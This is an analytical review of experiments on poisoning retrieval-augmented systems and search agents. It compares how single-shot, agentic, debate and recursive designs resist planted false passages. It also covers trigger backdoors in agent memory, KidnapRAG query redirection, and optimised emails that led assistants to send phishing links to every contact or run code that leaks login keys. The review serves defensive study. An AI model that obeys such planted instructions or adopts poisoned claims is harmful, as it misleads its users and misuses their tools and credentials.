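The agentic and recursive systems gave wrong answers equally often. Their ASRs differ mainly because the agent left 18.2% of questions undecided and the recursive system only 1.5%. The recursive system gave more correct answers overall, but even with a clean corpus it answered 6.8% of questions incorrectly, compared with 2.3% for the agent.

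How much an undecided answer matters depends on who or what receives it. An employee who sees two hotel limits for Zurich can check the policy, but software that takes the first figure in the answer might file a claim that the policy forbids.

### The retrieval effect and the content effect

The systems retrieved the adversarial passage almost every time, but the single-shot system and the agent's first search each retrieved the plain passage for only about 61.5% of questions. The adversarial passage was also more persuasive once the model had read it.

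To separate these advantages, Korn took the questions for which a system retrieved both passages, each in its own run. Call this set Q<sub>∩</sub>. Retrieval is the same for both attacks on these questions, so the difference in ASR must come from the text. This difference is the content effect, and the retrieval effect is whatever remains of the overall gap:

$$\text{Content effect}=\text{ASR}_{\text{adv}}(Q_\cap)-\text{ASR}_{\text{plain}}(Q_\cap)$$

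$$\text{Retrieval effect}=\left(\text{ASR}_{\text{adv}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{plain}}\right)-\text{Content effect}$$

The ASRs in the second formula cover all 921 questions. For the single-shot system, they were 83.0% and 32.8%, a gap of 50.2 percentage points. The content effect was 32.2 points, which leaves 18.0 for retrieval. For the agent, the ASRs were 45.9% and 11.4%, a gap of 34.5 points, with 30.2 from content and 4.3 from retrieval.

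| Design | Gap between the attacks | Retrieval effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot | 50.2 | 18.0 | 32.2 |
| Agentic | 34.5 | 4.3 | 30.2 |
| Debate | 17.7 | 19.5 | −1.8 |
| Recursive | 8.4 | 0.2 | 8.2 |

Content accounts for about 64% of the gap for the single-shot system and 88% for the agent. Korn therefore suggests focusing defences for these systems on the stage where the model reads the documents, for example by checking whether the answer agrees with the evidence as a whole.

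Even though the agent's retrieval effect is small, a perfect filter on its search results would prevent nearly all the successful attacks, because a planted passage that never reaches the agent can't mislead it. The effect is small because the formula measures extra retrieval at the plain passage's success rate. Plain passages that reached the agent succeeded only 17.1% of the time, so retrieving more of them would add few successes, while retrieving more adversarial passages would add many.

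Korn's figures give a rough estimate of the ASR if an attacker had only one of the two advantages. On the questions in Q<sub>∩</sub>, the adversarial passage misled the agent about 17.1 + 30.2 = 47.3% of the time. If the agent retrieved that passage for only 61.5% of questions, its ASR would be about 0.615 × 47.3 = 29%, plus about 1% for questions on which it gave the false answer without retrieving the passage in its first search. The middle two rows of this table are estimates of this kind, and the other two are measurements.

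| Planted passage | Single-shot ASR | Agentic ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial text, retrieved almost every time | 83.0% | 45.9% |
| Adversarial text, retrieved as often as the plain passage | about 53% | about 30% |
| Plain text, retrieved every time | about 52% | about 17% |
| Plain text, retrieved for about 61.5% of questions | 32.8% | 11.4% |

For the single-shot system, removing either advantage would lower ASR by about the same amount. For the agent, removing the ranking advantage would lower ASR from 46% to about 30%, while removing the persuasive advantage would lower it to about 17%. This supports Korn's advice to protect the reading stage of an agent, but the benefit from better retrieval is much larger than 4.3 points.

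Telling the model to be careful may not protect it from a planted document. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested a single-shot system running Llama 3 8B with one planted passage per question. When they added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the share of answers that endorsed the false claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. A stronger model might follow such an instruction better, but the warning still needs testing before anyone relies on it.

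### Why searching again may help

Korn suggests that an agent can look for corroboration and side with the majority of its sources. For example, when asked who became chief executive of Wipro, an Indian technology company, in 2016, the single-shot system gave only the planted name. The agent reported that its documents conflicted, with several naming Abid Ali Neemuchwala and one naming someone else. It correctly chose Neemuchwala because most of the documents supported him.

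However, the single-shot system also had ten passages and could have compared them. Korn doesn't report which documents the agent consulted after its first search, so additional evidence may not be what protected it. The agent also received passages as tool output and tended to describe its search in its answer. Either difference might have led the model to weigh the evidence more carefully. Better-chosen queries can't explain the result, because the agent's first search retrieved the adversarial passage almost every time.

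Zhang and colleagues provide a partial check, since they tested the same kind of adversarial text on IRCoT, which searches repeatedly but follows a more rigid procedure than Korn's agent. On the original Natural Questions corpus, where planted texts filled nearly all the top five places, IRCoT had an ASR of 87% and single-shot RAG had an ASR of 88%. With five additional correct texts per question in the corpus, the rates were 39% and 50%. With 30, they were 18% and 20%.

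Repeated searching therefore helped most when the first search returned a mixture of true and false texts. It helped little when planted texts dominated the results, and there was little left to improve when correct texts dominated. The largest difference, 11 points, is well below the 38-point gap between Korn's agent and single-shot system. The two experiments used different models and numbers of planted texts, but the larger gap suggests that Korn's agent benefited from more than the chance to search again.

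The evidence in the store also limits what an agent can find. If only one genuine page gives the Zurich hotel limit, further searches will return that page and the false one again, and the agent will have no majority to rely on.

### When the agent repeats the false argument

When the agent was wrong, it often repeated the planted document's argument against other sources. Korn searched the wrong answers for three phrases typical of the adversarial text. At least one appeared in 63% of the agent's 270 wrong answers, compared with 34% of the single-shot system's 668. Korn interprets this as a drawback of the search loop, which may give the model more chances to encounter and absorb the false argument.

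Two simpler explanations are possible. The single-shot system sometimes gave only a name, which left no room for an argument, while the agent tended to explain how it had reached its answer. The agent also rejected many of the planted passages that misled the single-shot system, so the ones that still misled it may have been those whose arguments it found convincing and therefore repeated.

In total, the agent repeated the phrases in about 170 answers and the single-shot system in about 227. The 63% figure is therefore weak evidence that repeated searching makes a model more susceptible. It still matters in practice, because an employee may find a false hotel limit more believable if the assistant also explains why the correct page is supposedly out of date.

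### Why the debate system rarely decided

Even with the clean corpus, the debate system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions, usually because it listed several possibilities. The planted documents made this more common.

Wang and colleagues designed MADAM-RAG partly for questions with more than one valid answer. Asked when Michael Jordan was born, the system should give one year for the basketball player and another for the professor of the same name. Assigning each document to a separate copy of the model also prevents the better-documented person from crowding out the other. But when one false document contradicts several true ones, the number of documents on each side is useful evidence. In one of Korn's examples, seven copies supported the correct origin of the name Marilyn and one supported the planted origin, yet the aggregator listed both as correct.

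The debate system's content effect was indistinguishable from zero. Korn suggests that debate may filter out persuasive language before it reaches the final answer. None of the system's wrong answers repeated the false argument, but there were only 14 of them. The system's tendency to list almost every answer it receives may also explain the result, since it would make the system about equally vulnerable to plain and persuasive text without any filtering.

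The reimplementation may be partly responsible for the poor results. Korn used a different model, and the copies read one another's full responses between rounds instead of the aggregator's summary. But the original design also had low accuracy on a test with conflicting documents and one correct answer. With GPT-4o-mini, Wang and colleagues reported 38.5%, well above the 21.0% for a single call with all the documents. The two experiments used different questions, so we can't tell from them how much accuracy the reimplementation lost.

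Showing the copies a disagreement can still help. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, tested a debate system whose copies shared a memory of facts. When the memory passed on all the contradictory facts instead of selecting one, successful attacks fell from 22 to 7 out of 122 poisoned items. Korn's debate system appears weakest at the final decision, since the copies usually pointed out the disagreement.

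### How much the recursive system gained from extra text

The recursive system had the lowest attack success rate with the adversarial passage, but the comparison was uneven. Its planted document was one of about 2,600 passages instead of one of ten, and the system could read whole articles on the subject. The extra text may have given it more correct evidence, recursive processing may have helped it compare that evidence, or both may have contributed. Korn proposes giving another system the same documents to separate these explanations, but most of the document collections were too long for GPT-5-mini to read at once.

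Two details make the recursive processing look less important. With the plain passage, the recursive system's ASR was 16.1%, about the same as the agent's 14.9%, even though it had much more text to draw on. Korn also placed the planted passage after the genuine passages from the same article, and in one case the system dismissed the false claim as part of an isolated, garbled passage. If an attacker could edit the middle of a real article, the false claim might be harder to spot.

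The advantage might disappear with a smaller document store. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) found that recursive systems often did worse than the same model without recursion when the input was shorter than about 131,000 tokens. The median input in Korn's experiment was about 212,000 tokens. The recursive system also cost an estimated six cents per question, compared with about a tenth of a cent for the agent.

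### Other models, questions and attackers

One researcher ran this comparison with one model, so the size of the agent's advantage is uncertain for other models. *DenialRAG* (2026) tested five single-document attacks on eight models from four vendors and found that the attacks lost effectiveness at different rates from one group of models to another. A stronger model might narrow the gap by resisting the adversarial text in the single-shot system too. GPT-5-mini could also probably answer many of the questions from its training, which it could not do for questions about a company's internal rules.

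The questions were simple factual ones that usually need a single piece of evidence, whereas agents often do longer tasks, in which an attacker can spread an attack over several searches. The type of answer also mattered. The adversarial passage misled all four designs on 119 questions, whose correct answers had a median length of 15 characters, and none of them on 114 questions, whose correct answers had a median length of 56. Korn suggests that short answers, such as names and dates, are easier to replace with a plausible falsehood, and a hotel limit is also a short answer.

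The planted documents were not adapted to any of the designs. *PURPOSE* (2026) describes an attack on systems that resolve conflicts between documents, and reports that it worked better against them than earlier attacks did. An attacker who knew that a company used an agent might therefore do better than 44%. But Korn used embedding search alone, and the adversarial passage might reach the model less often in a system with a reranker.

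GPT-5-mini also judged the answers. Its labels agreed with human labels on 86.5% of 384 responses, and it identified confidently wrong answers well. It was much worse at recognising correct answers that also warned of a conflict, and human labels confirmed fewer than half of the cases it put in this category. It put 14.9% of the agent's responses to the adversarial attack in this category and 7.5% of the single-shot system's, but the true rates are probably about half as high. The agent therefore rarely told the user about the planted document, even when it had rejected the false claim. These labelling errors barely affect the main comparison, because correct answers count as correct with or without a warning.

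## Experiments on agents that search many times

Korn's experiment mainly tested how an agent weighs a planted passage that its first search returned. An agent that keeps searching also has more chances to find such a passage. Mishra and colleagues make this argument about planted instructions, and it also applies to planted claims. Other experiments show that agents can often encounter planted content and readily accept it, especially when the true answer is much harder to find than the false one.

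### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

Suppose that each search has the same probability *p* of returning the planted document and that the searches are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* searches returns it is:

$$P(\text{exposed})=1-(1-p)^n$$

The next table gives illustrative figures, calculated by assuming that *p* is 10% and multiplying the chance of exposure by the rates at which Korn's systems adopted a plain false passage they had retrieved.

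| System | Searches | Chance of exposure | Adoption rate | Chance of the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot | 1 | 10% | 52.1% | 5.2% |
| Agentic | 3 | 27% | 17.1% | 4.6% |
| Agentic | 8 | 57% | 17.1% | 9.7% |

With three searches, the agent's greater resistance slightly outweighs its greater exposure. A fourth search would raise its risk to 5.9%, above that of the single-shot system. Korn's more persuasive adversarial passage misled the single-shot system 83.0% of the time and the agent 45.9%. With that passage, the agent would be at greater risk than the single-shot system after only two searches.

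The agent's risk from the plain passage cannot exceed 17.1%, no matter how often it searches, so the agent is safer than the single-shot system if a single search has more than about a 33% chance of returning the passage (17.1 divided by 52.1). The repeated-exposure argument is therefore strongest for documents that are hard to find.

In Korn's own results, later searches added very little harm. The agent gave the false answer to 17.1% of the questions whose first search returned the passage. These were roughly 61.5% of all questions, so they account for about 10.5 percentage points of the agent's overall 11.4% ASR. The remaining 0.9 points come from questions whose first search missed the passage, and the agent gave the false answer to only about 2% of those. But the questions were simple, and an agent that finds a good answer in its first ten passages has little reason to search again.

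### Why the searches are not independent

Searches within one task usually concern the same subject, so they tend to return the same pages. If all eight searches return identical results, the chance of exposure stays at 10% and the agent's risk is only 1.7%. But one search can also make exposure more likely in the next, because a page it returns may contain words that lead the next query to the planted document.

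The other assumptions are doubtful too. An agent may stop as soon as it finds an answer, so the number of searches depends on what it retrieves. Its adoption rate may fall as it reads more correct documents, or rise if it keeps seeing the false claim.

Zhang and colleagues' study of publicly editable pages provides some evidence on how much search results overlap across questions. They grouped 176 questions into 11 topics. For each of three open deep-research agents, at least ten topics had an editable page that the agent retrieved for more than one question. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in the product-comparison topic.

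The researchers then simulated adding a short promotion for a fictitious product or business to one frequently retrieved page per topic. They altered the search results before the agent received them, without changing any real web pages. The table compares how much each agent retrieved with how often it received the altered text.

| Agent | Different pages retrieved per question | Runs in which the agent received the altered text |
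|---|---|---|
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 57.4% |
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 60.6% |
| STORM | 28.4 | 76.2% |

STORM retrieved almost five times as many pages as OmniThink, but its exposure was only 19 percentage points higher. If each page were an independent draw with the same chance of being the altered one, OmniThink's rate would imply about 98% for STORM. The comparison is rough because the agents search differently and the altered pages were not always the same, but it suggests that assuming independence overstates how quickly exposure grows with the number of pages retrieved.

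It also shows that exposure can be high from the start. The researchers chose pages that the agents already retrieved often, so these rates do not apply to an arbitrary page. On topics such as weight-loss supplements, where the agents rarely returned to the same editable page, exposure was close to zero.

In runs where the agent received the altered text, between 38% and 51% of the reports mentioned the fictitious product or business. Co-STORM received the altered text in 60.6% of runs and mentioned the product or business in 50.6% of those, or 30.7% of all runs. Most of the requests were for advice or recommendations, which have no single correct answer. An extra restaurant in a list doesn't contradict anything else the agent has read, so competing evidence offers less protection than it did in Korn's experiment.

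### Hard questions with a ready-made false answer

Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested search agents on 641 much harder questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark in which the agent must find the one answer that fits several clues. One question is about a humorous fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, received help from ascetics and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes, and the answer is Plastic Man. The agents ran on gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two open models from OpenAI. The planted answers were mistakes other models had made on the same questions, so they were at least plausible.

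In one experiment, the researchers placed a false document directly into the results of one of an agent's first five searches. The agents gave the planted answer in about 80% of cases, and the choice of search made little difference. Accuracy fell almost to zero. The larger model recovered slightly more often when the document arrived in the fourth or fifth search, but its accuracy remained far below normal.

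In a more realistic experiment, the agents had to find the false document themselves among more than 100,000 clean ones. The larger model gave the planted answer to 22.9% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. If it adopted the planted answer about 80% of the times it retrieved the document, it must have retrieved it for roughly 29% of the questions. On that estimate, the agent gave the planted answer less often here mainly because it often failed to find the document, not because it was better at rejecting it.

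Accuracy fell by 12.9 percentage points, but 22.9% of answers matched the planted one, so about ten points of the attack's success probably came from questions that the agent would have got wrong anyway. These cases can still matter, because a wrong answer chosen by the attacker may do more damage than an arbitrary one.

Salesforce also tested documents that each addressed only part of a question, to represent an attacker who knows the subject but not the exact request. With three such documents per question, the larger model gave the planted answer in 18.5% of cases. This is not much below 22.9%, so not knowing the user's exact question may hinder an attacker less than it first appears.

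The 80% adoption rate is far above the 17.1% for Korn's agent. With a clean corpus, Korn's agent answered 92.4% of its questions correctly, while Salesforce's larger model answered only 21.9% of its questions correctly. Salesforce's agents usually had no correct answer to compare with the false one.

### Early stopping and false confidence

After retrieving a false document, Salesforce's agents searched less and reported more confidence in their answers. Salesforce says they switched from looking for an answer to verifying the one in the document. They often found no support for that answer but gave it anyway. For a well-documented subject, failing to find a second source should have made them less confident.

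An agent that finds a false document early may stop before running the searches that would have corrected the error, and so lose much of the benefit of being able to search again. In the travel example, the assistant might find a false limit of 500 francs in its first search and never open the schedule that lists 260. The repeated-exposure formula doesn't account for early stopping because it treats the number of searches as fixed.

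However, agents do not always search less. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four collections of fictional websites with 15,476 articles in total. The articles described invented people, organisations and events, so a model could not answer from its training. They asked 587 questions, ten times each, with and without one false article at the top of the first search results. The agents could then search and read for up to 100 rounds of tool use.

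| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with the false article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

GPT-5 made an average of 6.45 tool calls per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. It did not stop earlier, nor did it search much more to investigate the contradiction. The models remained highly confident even though their accuracy fell sharply. More searching would not always have helped. In one run, GPT-5 made 162 tool calls while trying to build a timeline and still put the events in the wrong order.

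The correct answers were available, as several independent articles supported the true claims and typically only one supported the false claim. In a small sample from one of the four collections, people using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it.

The difference from Korn's questions may come from how easily the agent could use the correct evidence. Shah and Ozgur designed the collections so that the agent had to combine several articles to get the complete correct answer, while the false article gave a detailed answer on its own. BrowseComp questions create a similar imbalance. In Korn's experiment, a single genuine passage could answer the question, as could the false one. Correct documents may protect an agent much less when it has to piece the answer together.

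These results also show that an agent's stated confidence is a poor warning sign. Mishra and colleagues describe one way that confidence could grow without justification: the agent uses a false claim in its next query, retrieves passages that appear to support the claim and becomes more certain. Salesforce's results suggest that a single document that matches every clue can make an agent confident even without such passages.

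### Documents that steer the next search

A planted document can also change what the agent looks for next. In *KidnapRAG*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested an attack in which retrieved documents lead the agent away from the user's question and towards further planted documents. They tested it on ReAct, an agent framework that alternates between reasoning and searching, and WebThinker, a framework designed for reasoning models. They ran each framework with two open models on 100 questions from each of three datasets, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. All the questions required the agent to connect several facts.

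Across these 12 combinations, KidnapRAG had an ASR between 0.23 and 0.78, while PoisonedRAG had an ASR between 0.00 and 0.10. KidnapRAG's success depended on redirecting the agent over several searches. When the researchers combined the same content into one document, the ASR for one WebThinker model on HotpotQA fell from 0.51 to 0.06. The agent loop lets a model correct an earlier mistake, but it can also lead the model further from the original question.

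The comparison with PoisonedRAG is less informative than it looks because the attacker in the main experiment wanted the agent to output a harmful phrase, which the researchers withheld from publication. PoisonedRAG plants false claims to support a wrong answer. A harmful phrase is not a believable answer to a question such as whether two plants are orchids, so an agent could reject it without knowing the correct answer.

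An appendix repeats the experiment with a database command as the target. KidnapRAG's attack success rate was between 0.17 and 0.66, and PoisonedRAG's was between 0.00 and 0.02. KidnapRAG therefore works for more than one target. But a database command is no more plausible as an answer than a harmful phrase, so neither experiment measures how often PoisonedRAG would have persuaded these agents to give an ordinary wrong answer.

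In the main experiment, PoisonedRAG still lowered the share of responses containing the correct answer in all 12 combinations, by between 7 and 24 percentage points. With one WebThinker model on 2WikiMultihopQA, that share fell from 57% to 34% while the ASR was 2%. The agents rarely produced the harmful phrase, but the planted documents often stopped them from answering correctly, an effect that the ASR does not measure.

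KidnapRAG was significantly more successful than the strongest older attack in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, which ran Qwen2.5-32B on ReAct, Choi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between KidnapRAG and an older form of planted instruction. The older attack had an ASR of 0.35, 0.61 and 0.53 on the three datasets, compared with 0.39, 0.66 and 0.54 for KidnapRAG.

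The main experiment gave every attack favourable conditions, because the attacker could see the agent's search queries and planted five documents for each query. The researchers also tested WebThinker against an attacker who couldn't see the agent's intermediate steps. In that test, KidnapRAG's ASR was between 0.23 and 0.38. In both cases, they assumed that the search system would index the planted documents, which is not certain on the open web.

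### How agents can look both robust and fragile

Choi and colleagues say that agents resist older poisoning attacks better than single-shot systems do, whereas Salesforce found that a single false document usually misled agents. Both findings can be right because the experiments differed in several important ways.

| Experiment | What the attacker wanted | Correct without an attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
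| Korn's agent, plain passage in its first search | A plausible wrong answer | 92.4% | 17.1% |
| Salesforce, document placed in the results | A plausible wrong answer | 21.9% for the larger model | About 80% |
| Salesforce, document among 100,000 others | A plausible wrong answer | 21.9% for the larger model | 22.9% for the larger model |
| Choi and colleagues, PoisonedRAG | A harmful phrase | 17% to 75% | 0% to 10% |
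| Choi and colleagues, KidnapRAG | A harmful phrase | 17% to 75% | 23% to 78% |

The type of target probably explains much of the difference between Salesforce's results and the low rates for PoisonedRAG. Salesforce's planted answers were plausible replies to the user's question, so an agent needed evidence to reject them. The harmful phrase used as the target in the PoisonedRAG tests with low rates was recognisably out of place. RAG Security Bench supports this explanation. In its tests, PoisonedRAG attacks that targeted plausible wrong answers succeeded in 60% of trials against IRCoT, which also searches repeatedly.

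Question difficulty matters too. An agent that can find the correct answer can compare it with the planted one, but Salesforce's agents could seldom find it. Choi and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern. Without an attack, all four models were least accurate on MuSiQue. KidnapRAG was also most successful on MuSiQue for all four models with the harmful phrase, but for only three of them with the database command. Difficulty may not be the only cause, because the MuSiQue corpus had about 48,000 documents, while the HotpotQA corpus had 5.2 million.

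The amount of competing evidence also depends on how much the attacker plants. Choi and colleagues' five documents per query could fill most of the agent's search results, whereas Korn and Salesforce's main experiments used one false document per question. A shortage of planted text therefore doesn't explain PoisonedRAG's low attack success rate against agents. A better test of the agents' resistance would compare plausible wrong answers with harmful phrases, using the same questions and the same number of planted documents.

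### Newer models and deep-research products

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer tasks. They ran two open deep-research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. The systems wrote reports on 100 research tasks, and the researchers added documents supporting a false conclusion to the sources the systems could retrieve. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it only mentioned or refuted it.

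Without added documents, no report endorsed the false conclusion. With one added document, an average of 54.7% did. The average was 61.0% with three documents and 58.3% with five. Since further documents with the same message made little difference, these results suggest that repeated searches add risk mainly by making an agent more likely to find at least one.

When a system encountered the documents made a much larger difference. On average, 40.5% of reports endorsed the conclusion when the system encountered the documents before starting its research, 44.2% when it encountered them during the research and 85.5% when it encountered them just before writing its report. For WebThinker, the rate was 27.7% with the earliest timing and 87.7% with the latest. Further research may let a system find contradictory evidence, but a document encountered early can also drop out when the system condenses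 its notes, so the difference does not measure correction alone.

Salesforce found that it made almost no difference whether agents encountered a false answer in the first search, the fifth or in between. Its agents could stop once they had an answer, and they searched less after finding a false one. A deep-research system usually has to complete a longer plan before writing its report, which may explain why an early encounter did less harm.

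The three models used in the research systems could identify false documents when asked to check them. Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues asked five models with web search, including these three, to check each document, and kept only those that all five classified as misleading. However, the three models often relied on similar documents when writing reports. These failures had more to do with when the systems checked their sources than with whether the models could check them.

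More capable models were not consistently safer. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored highest of the three on a general index of model ability, but it also had the highest adoption rate in WebThinker, at 60%. Intern-S1-Pro, which scored lowest on the index, had the highest adoption rate in DeerFlow, at 76%. System design and model choice therefore have to be tested together.

The researchers also tested Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product from Google. It endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three, so adding documents had a larger effect than it did for the open systems. With three documents, the rate was 54% when they appeared to come from highly authoritative institutions and 8% when they appeared to come from obscure ones.

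These figures don't show how often Gemini would find such documents on the web. The researchers could not alter its web search, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local files and left the web search on. Gemini therefore always had access to the documents, and it may have relied on them more because they appeared to come from the user.

Exposure to manipulated web pages is likely to vary between products. In the reports that commercial systems wrote for Zhang and colleagues' 176 questions, 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations were to platforms with user-generated content, compared with 0.4% (three of 748) for OpenAI Deep Research. The difference suggests that an attacker who can edit only public forums and wikis would have fewer opportunities to influence OpenAI's reports, although its system may have read more of these pages than it cited.

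## Experiments on agents that act on what they retrieve

An agent that can send email, run code or change records may do harm before anyone sees its output, whereas a person who reads a misleading report can check it before relying on it. In experiments on such agents, attack success rates range from almost zero to 100%, depending on which action the attacker wants, how the user words the request and whether the agent has a second source to consult.

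### Planted examples and a trigger in the request

AgentPoison, by Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), was an early attack on agents that retrieve from a store. The researchers tested it on an agent that plans a self-driving car's movements, one that answers questions and one that works with patients' health records. Instead of reference documents, the driving and health-record agents retrieve the past cases most similar to the current request and use them as examples to follow.

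A planted case shows the agent a harmful response, such as stopping suddenly on the road or deleting a patient's data. It also contains a trigger, a short phrase the attacker chose. When a user's request contains the trigger, the agent tends to retrieve the planted cases. For other requests it retrieves ordinary ones, and its accuracy on those requests fell by less than one percentage point on average. Routine testing would therefore be unlikely to reveal the attack.

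Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could add a few entries to the store, either because another company hosts it or because it draws on public pages such as Wikipedia. They also assumed that the attacker knew the embedding model's parameters, although triggers designed for one embedding model often worked on others. The table averages their results over four combinations of language model and retriever.

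| Agent | Entries in the store | Planted entries | Every retrieved entry was planted | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 (0.09%) | 81.2% | 57.5% |
| Question answering | 10,000 | 4 (0.04%) | 63.8% | 68.5% |
| Health records | About 700 | 2 (0.29%) | 98.4% | 61.6% |

Chen and colleagues report in their abstract an average success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, but their detailed results only partly support these figures. The average success rate was 81.2% for retrieval but 62.6% for harmful outcomes, such as a collision. More than 0.1% of the health-record store was poisoned.

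Even the 62.6% figure may overstate the effect of the planted cases. In one test of the health-record agent with Meta's Llama 3, the agent retrieved only planted cases for 96.7% of requests but took the intended action in 7.7% of those. The researchers still recorded a harmful outcome for 68.9% of requests, and most of those outcomes can't have come from the intended action. Some may have been ordinary mistakes, since this agent handled only about a third of requests correctly without an attack.

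The main objection to AgentPoison is that an ordinary user has no reason to type the trigger. A planted expense case in the travel assistant's store would do nothing until an employee used the attacker's phrase. The attacker therefore needs influence over the request as well as the store. That is conceivable if outsiders can send requests to a shared agent, or if users paste in text from elsewhere, but it assumes much more than the ability to edit a wiki page. Rewording the request doesn't reliably remove the trigger's effect. When a language model rephrased each request, the harmful outcome still occurred in 50% of driving trials and 62% of question-answering trials.

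In RAG Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues repeated AgentPoison on the question-answering task with seven newer models and adapted several other attacks to the same agent. They used 100 target questions and a store of 10,000 entries. The table shows the ASR for five of the models. In this version of AgentPoison, the attacker wanted the agent to answer that it didn't know, while the other three attacks aimed for a false answer.

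| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 83% | 35% | 4% | 16% | 59% |
| PoisonedRAG | 25% | 40% | 47% | 39% | 67% |
| Planted instruction to give a false answer | 28% | 44% | 33% | 75% | 93% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten variant | 51% | 65% | 66% | 84% | 94% |

No model was safest against every attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never gave the refusal that AgentPoison tries to trigger, but it was misled by PoisonedRAG more often than GPT-4o was. GPT-4o's low rate of misled answers under PoisonedRAG does not show that it was reliable, because it answered only 18% of those questions correctly. In most trials it gave neither the right answer nor the attacker's.

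The researchers adapted the other attacks by storing each planted entry under the target question's embedding. An outsider who can only submit text can't do this, because the system computes the embedding itself. These rates are therefore best read as attack success rates for cases where the planted entry is retrieved. The trial also scored only the agent's answers, so it can't show whether a misled agent would take a harmful action.

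### Why ordinary searches miss most planted instructions

Many experiments on planted instructions have skipped retrieval, for instance by having the user ask about the latest email and making that email the malicious one. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues criticised this practice and AgentPoison's reliance on a trigger. They asked whether a search for something else would ever return a planted instruction.

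The researchers used 11 public corpora of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, on subjects such as medicine, finance and fact checking. For each of 100 queries per corpus, they added one document containing a planted instruction and checked whether it ranked among the top five. Documents with ordinary planted instructions never ranked that high in any corpus.

The researchers then optimised the documents for retrieval. On most corpora, the retriever returned them for nearly every query. On the two hardest, MS MARCO and ArguAna, it typically returned them for more than 80% of queries. Corpus size made no visible difference, but a store was harder to attack when it held many genuine documents that closely matched the query. On MS MARCO, the fifth-ranked genuine document had an average similarity to the query of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. RAG Security Bench also found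 that adding correct texts made attacks harder.

The near-perfect rates apply when the attacker knows the query and can use the target's embedding model. A target using OpenAI's embedding model returned documents optimised for other models for at most 30% of queries. Chang and colleagues tested only embedding search, without keyword matching or a reranker.

Chang and colleagues found that ordinary planted instructions were never retrieved. This seems to conflict with Korn's experiment, in which the retriever returned plain false passages for about 61.5% of questions. Both used the Natural Questions corpus of about 2.7 million passages, so the size of the store can't explain the difference. Korn's systems received the top ten passages by dot product, while Chang and colleagues used the top five by cosine similarity. These choices could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

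The more important difference is the subject of the planted text. Korn's passages answered the user's question, so they were naturally similar to it, while Chang and colleagues' instructions were unrelated to the queries. A planted claim has to be about the user's subject to mislead anyone, which also makes it easy to retrieve, but a planted instruction can be about anything and may have no connection to what the user is looking for.

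The three-number embeddings from the travel example show how this works. The query about hotel limits is (3, 4, 0). A bare instruction about payment accounts might be (0, 0, 5), which has a cosine similarity of 0 to the query. A wiki page about hotel limits that also contains this instruction might be (4, 3, 2):

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{3\times4+4\times3+0\times2}{5\times\sqrt{4^2+3^2+2^2}}=\frac{24}{5\sqrt{29}}\approx0.89$$

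That is far above the 0.48 for the passage on parking, so the assistant would receive the page and the instruction with it.

*Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (2026) used a corpus that included forum-style pages with planted instructions, built from Reddit threads on the same subjects as the queries. A keyword search returned the relevant attack page among its top five results for 986 of 1,000 queries. The corpus had only several thousand pages, so the attack pages had fewer competitors than they would in a large store. Still, the result shows that planted instructions can be easy to retrieve when the surrounding page is relevant.

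### One email and an assistant's tools

Chang and colleagues also tested whether an agent would act on a planted instruction after retrieving it. They used the mailbox of one employee of Enron, a collapsed US energy company whose emails are public. Claude Sonnet 4 generated ten questions that this employee might often ask, such as how a particular business process works. For each question, the researchers added one malicious email to the mailbox.

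The assistant could search the mailbox, send email, look up contacts and run Python code. In a second setup, one agent coordinated others that searched, handled files or ran code. The researchers ran each question five times. The agents often rewrote the question before searching, but the optimised email still reached them in at least 98% of runs. The table gives results for the version of the email most similar to the agents' searches.

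| Intended effect of the email | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent gives a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| One agent sends an email with a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| One agent copies the malicious instructions into an email it sends | 18% | 64% |
| One agent sends a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| One agent runs code that leaks login keys | 2% | 22% |
| A team of agents runs code that leaks login keys | 80% | 36% |

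GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer in 16% of runs, but it sent the phishing link to all the user's contacts in 98%. A test of its answers alone would have made it seem fairly safe. An agent's resistance to false answers is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will misuse a tool.

The 80% figure, which the researchers round up to "over 80%" in their abstract, applies only to the team of agents. GPT-4o almost always declined to leak the keys when it worked alone. Chang and colleagues suggest that dividing the work removed the context the model needed. The agent that ran the code received it from another agent and saw neither the malicious email nor the user's question, so the code looked like a normal request.

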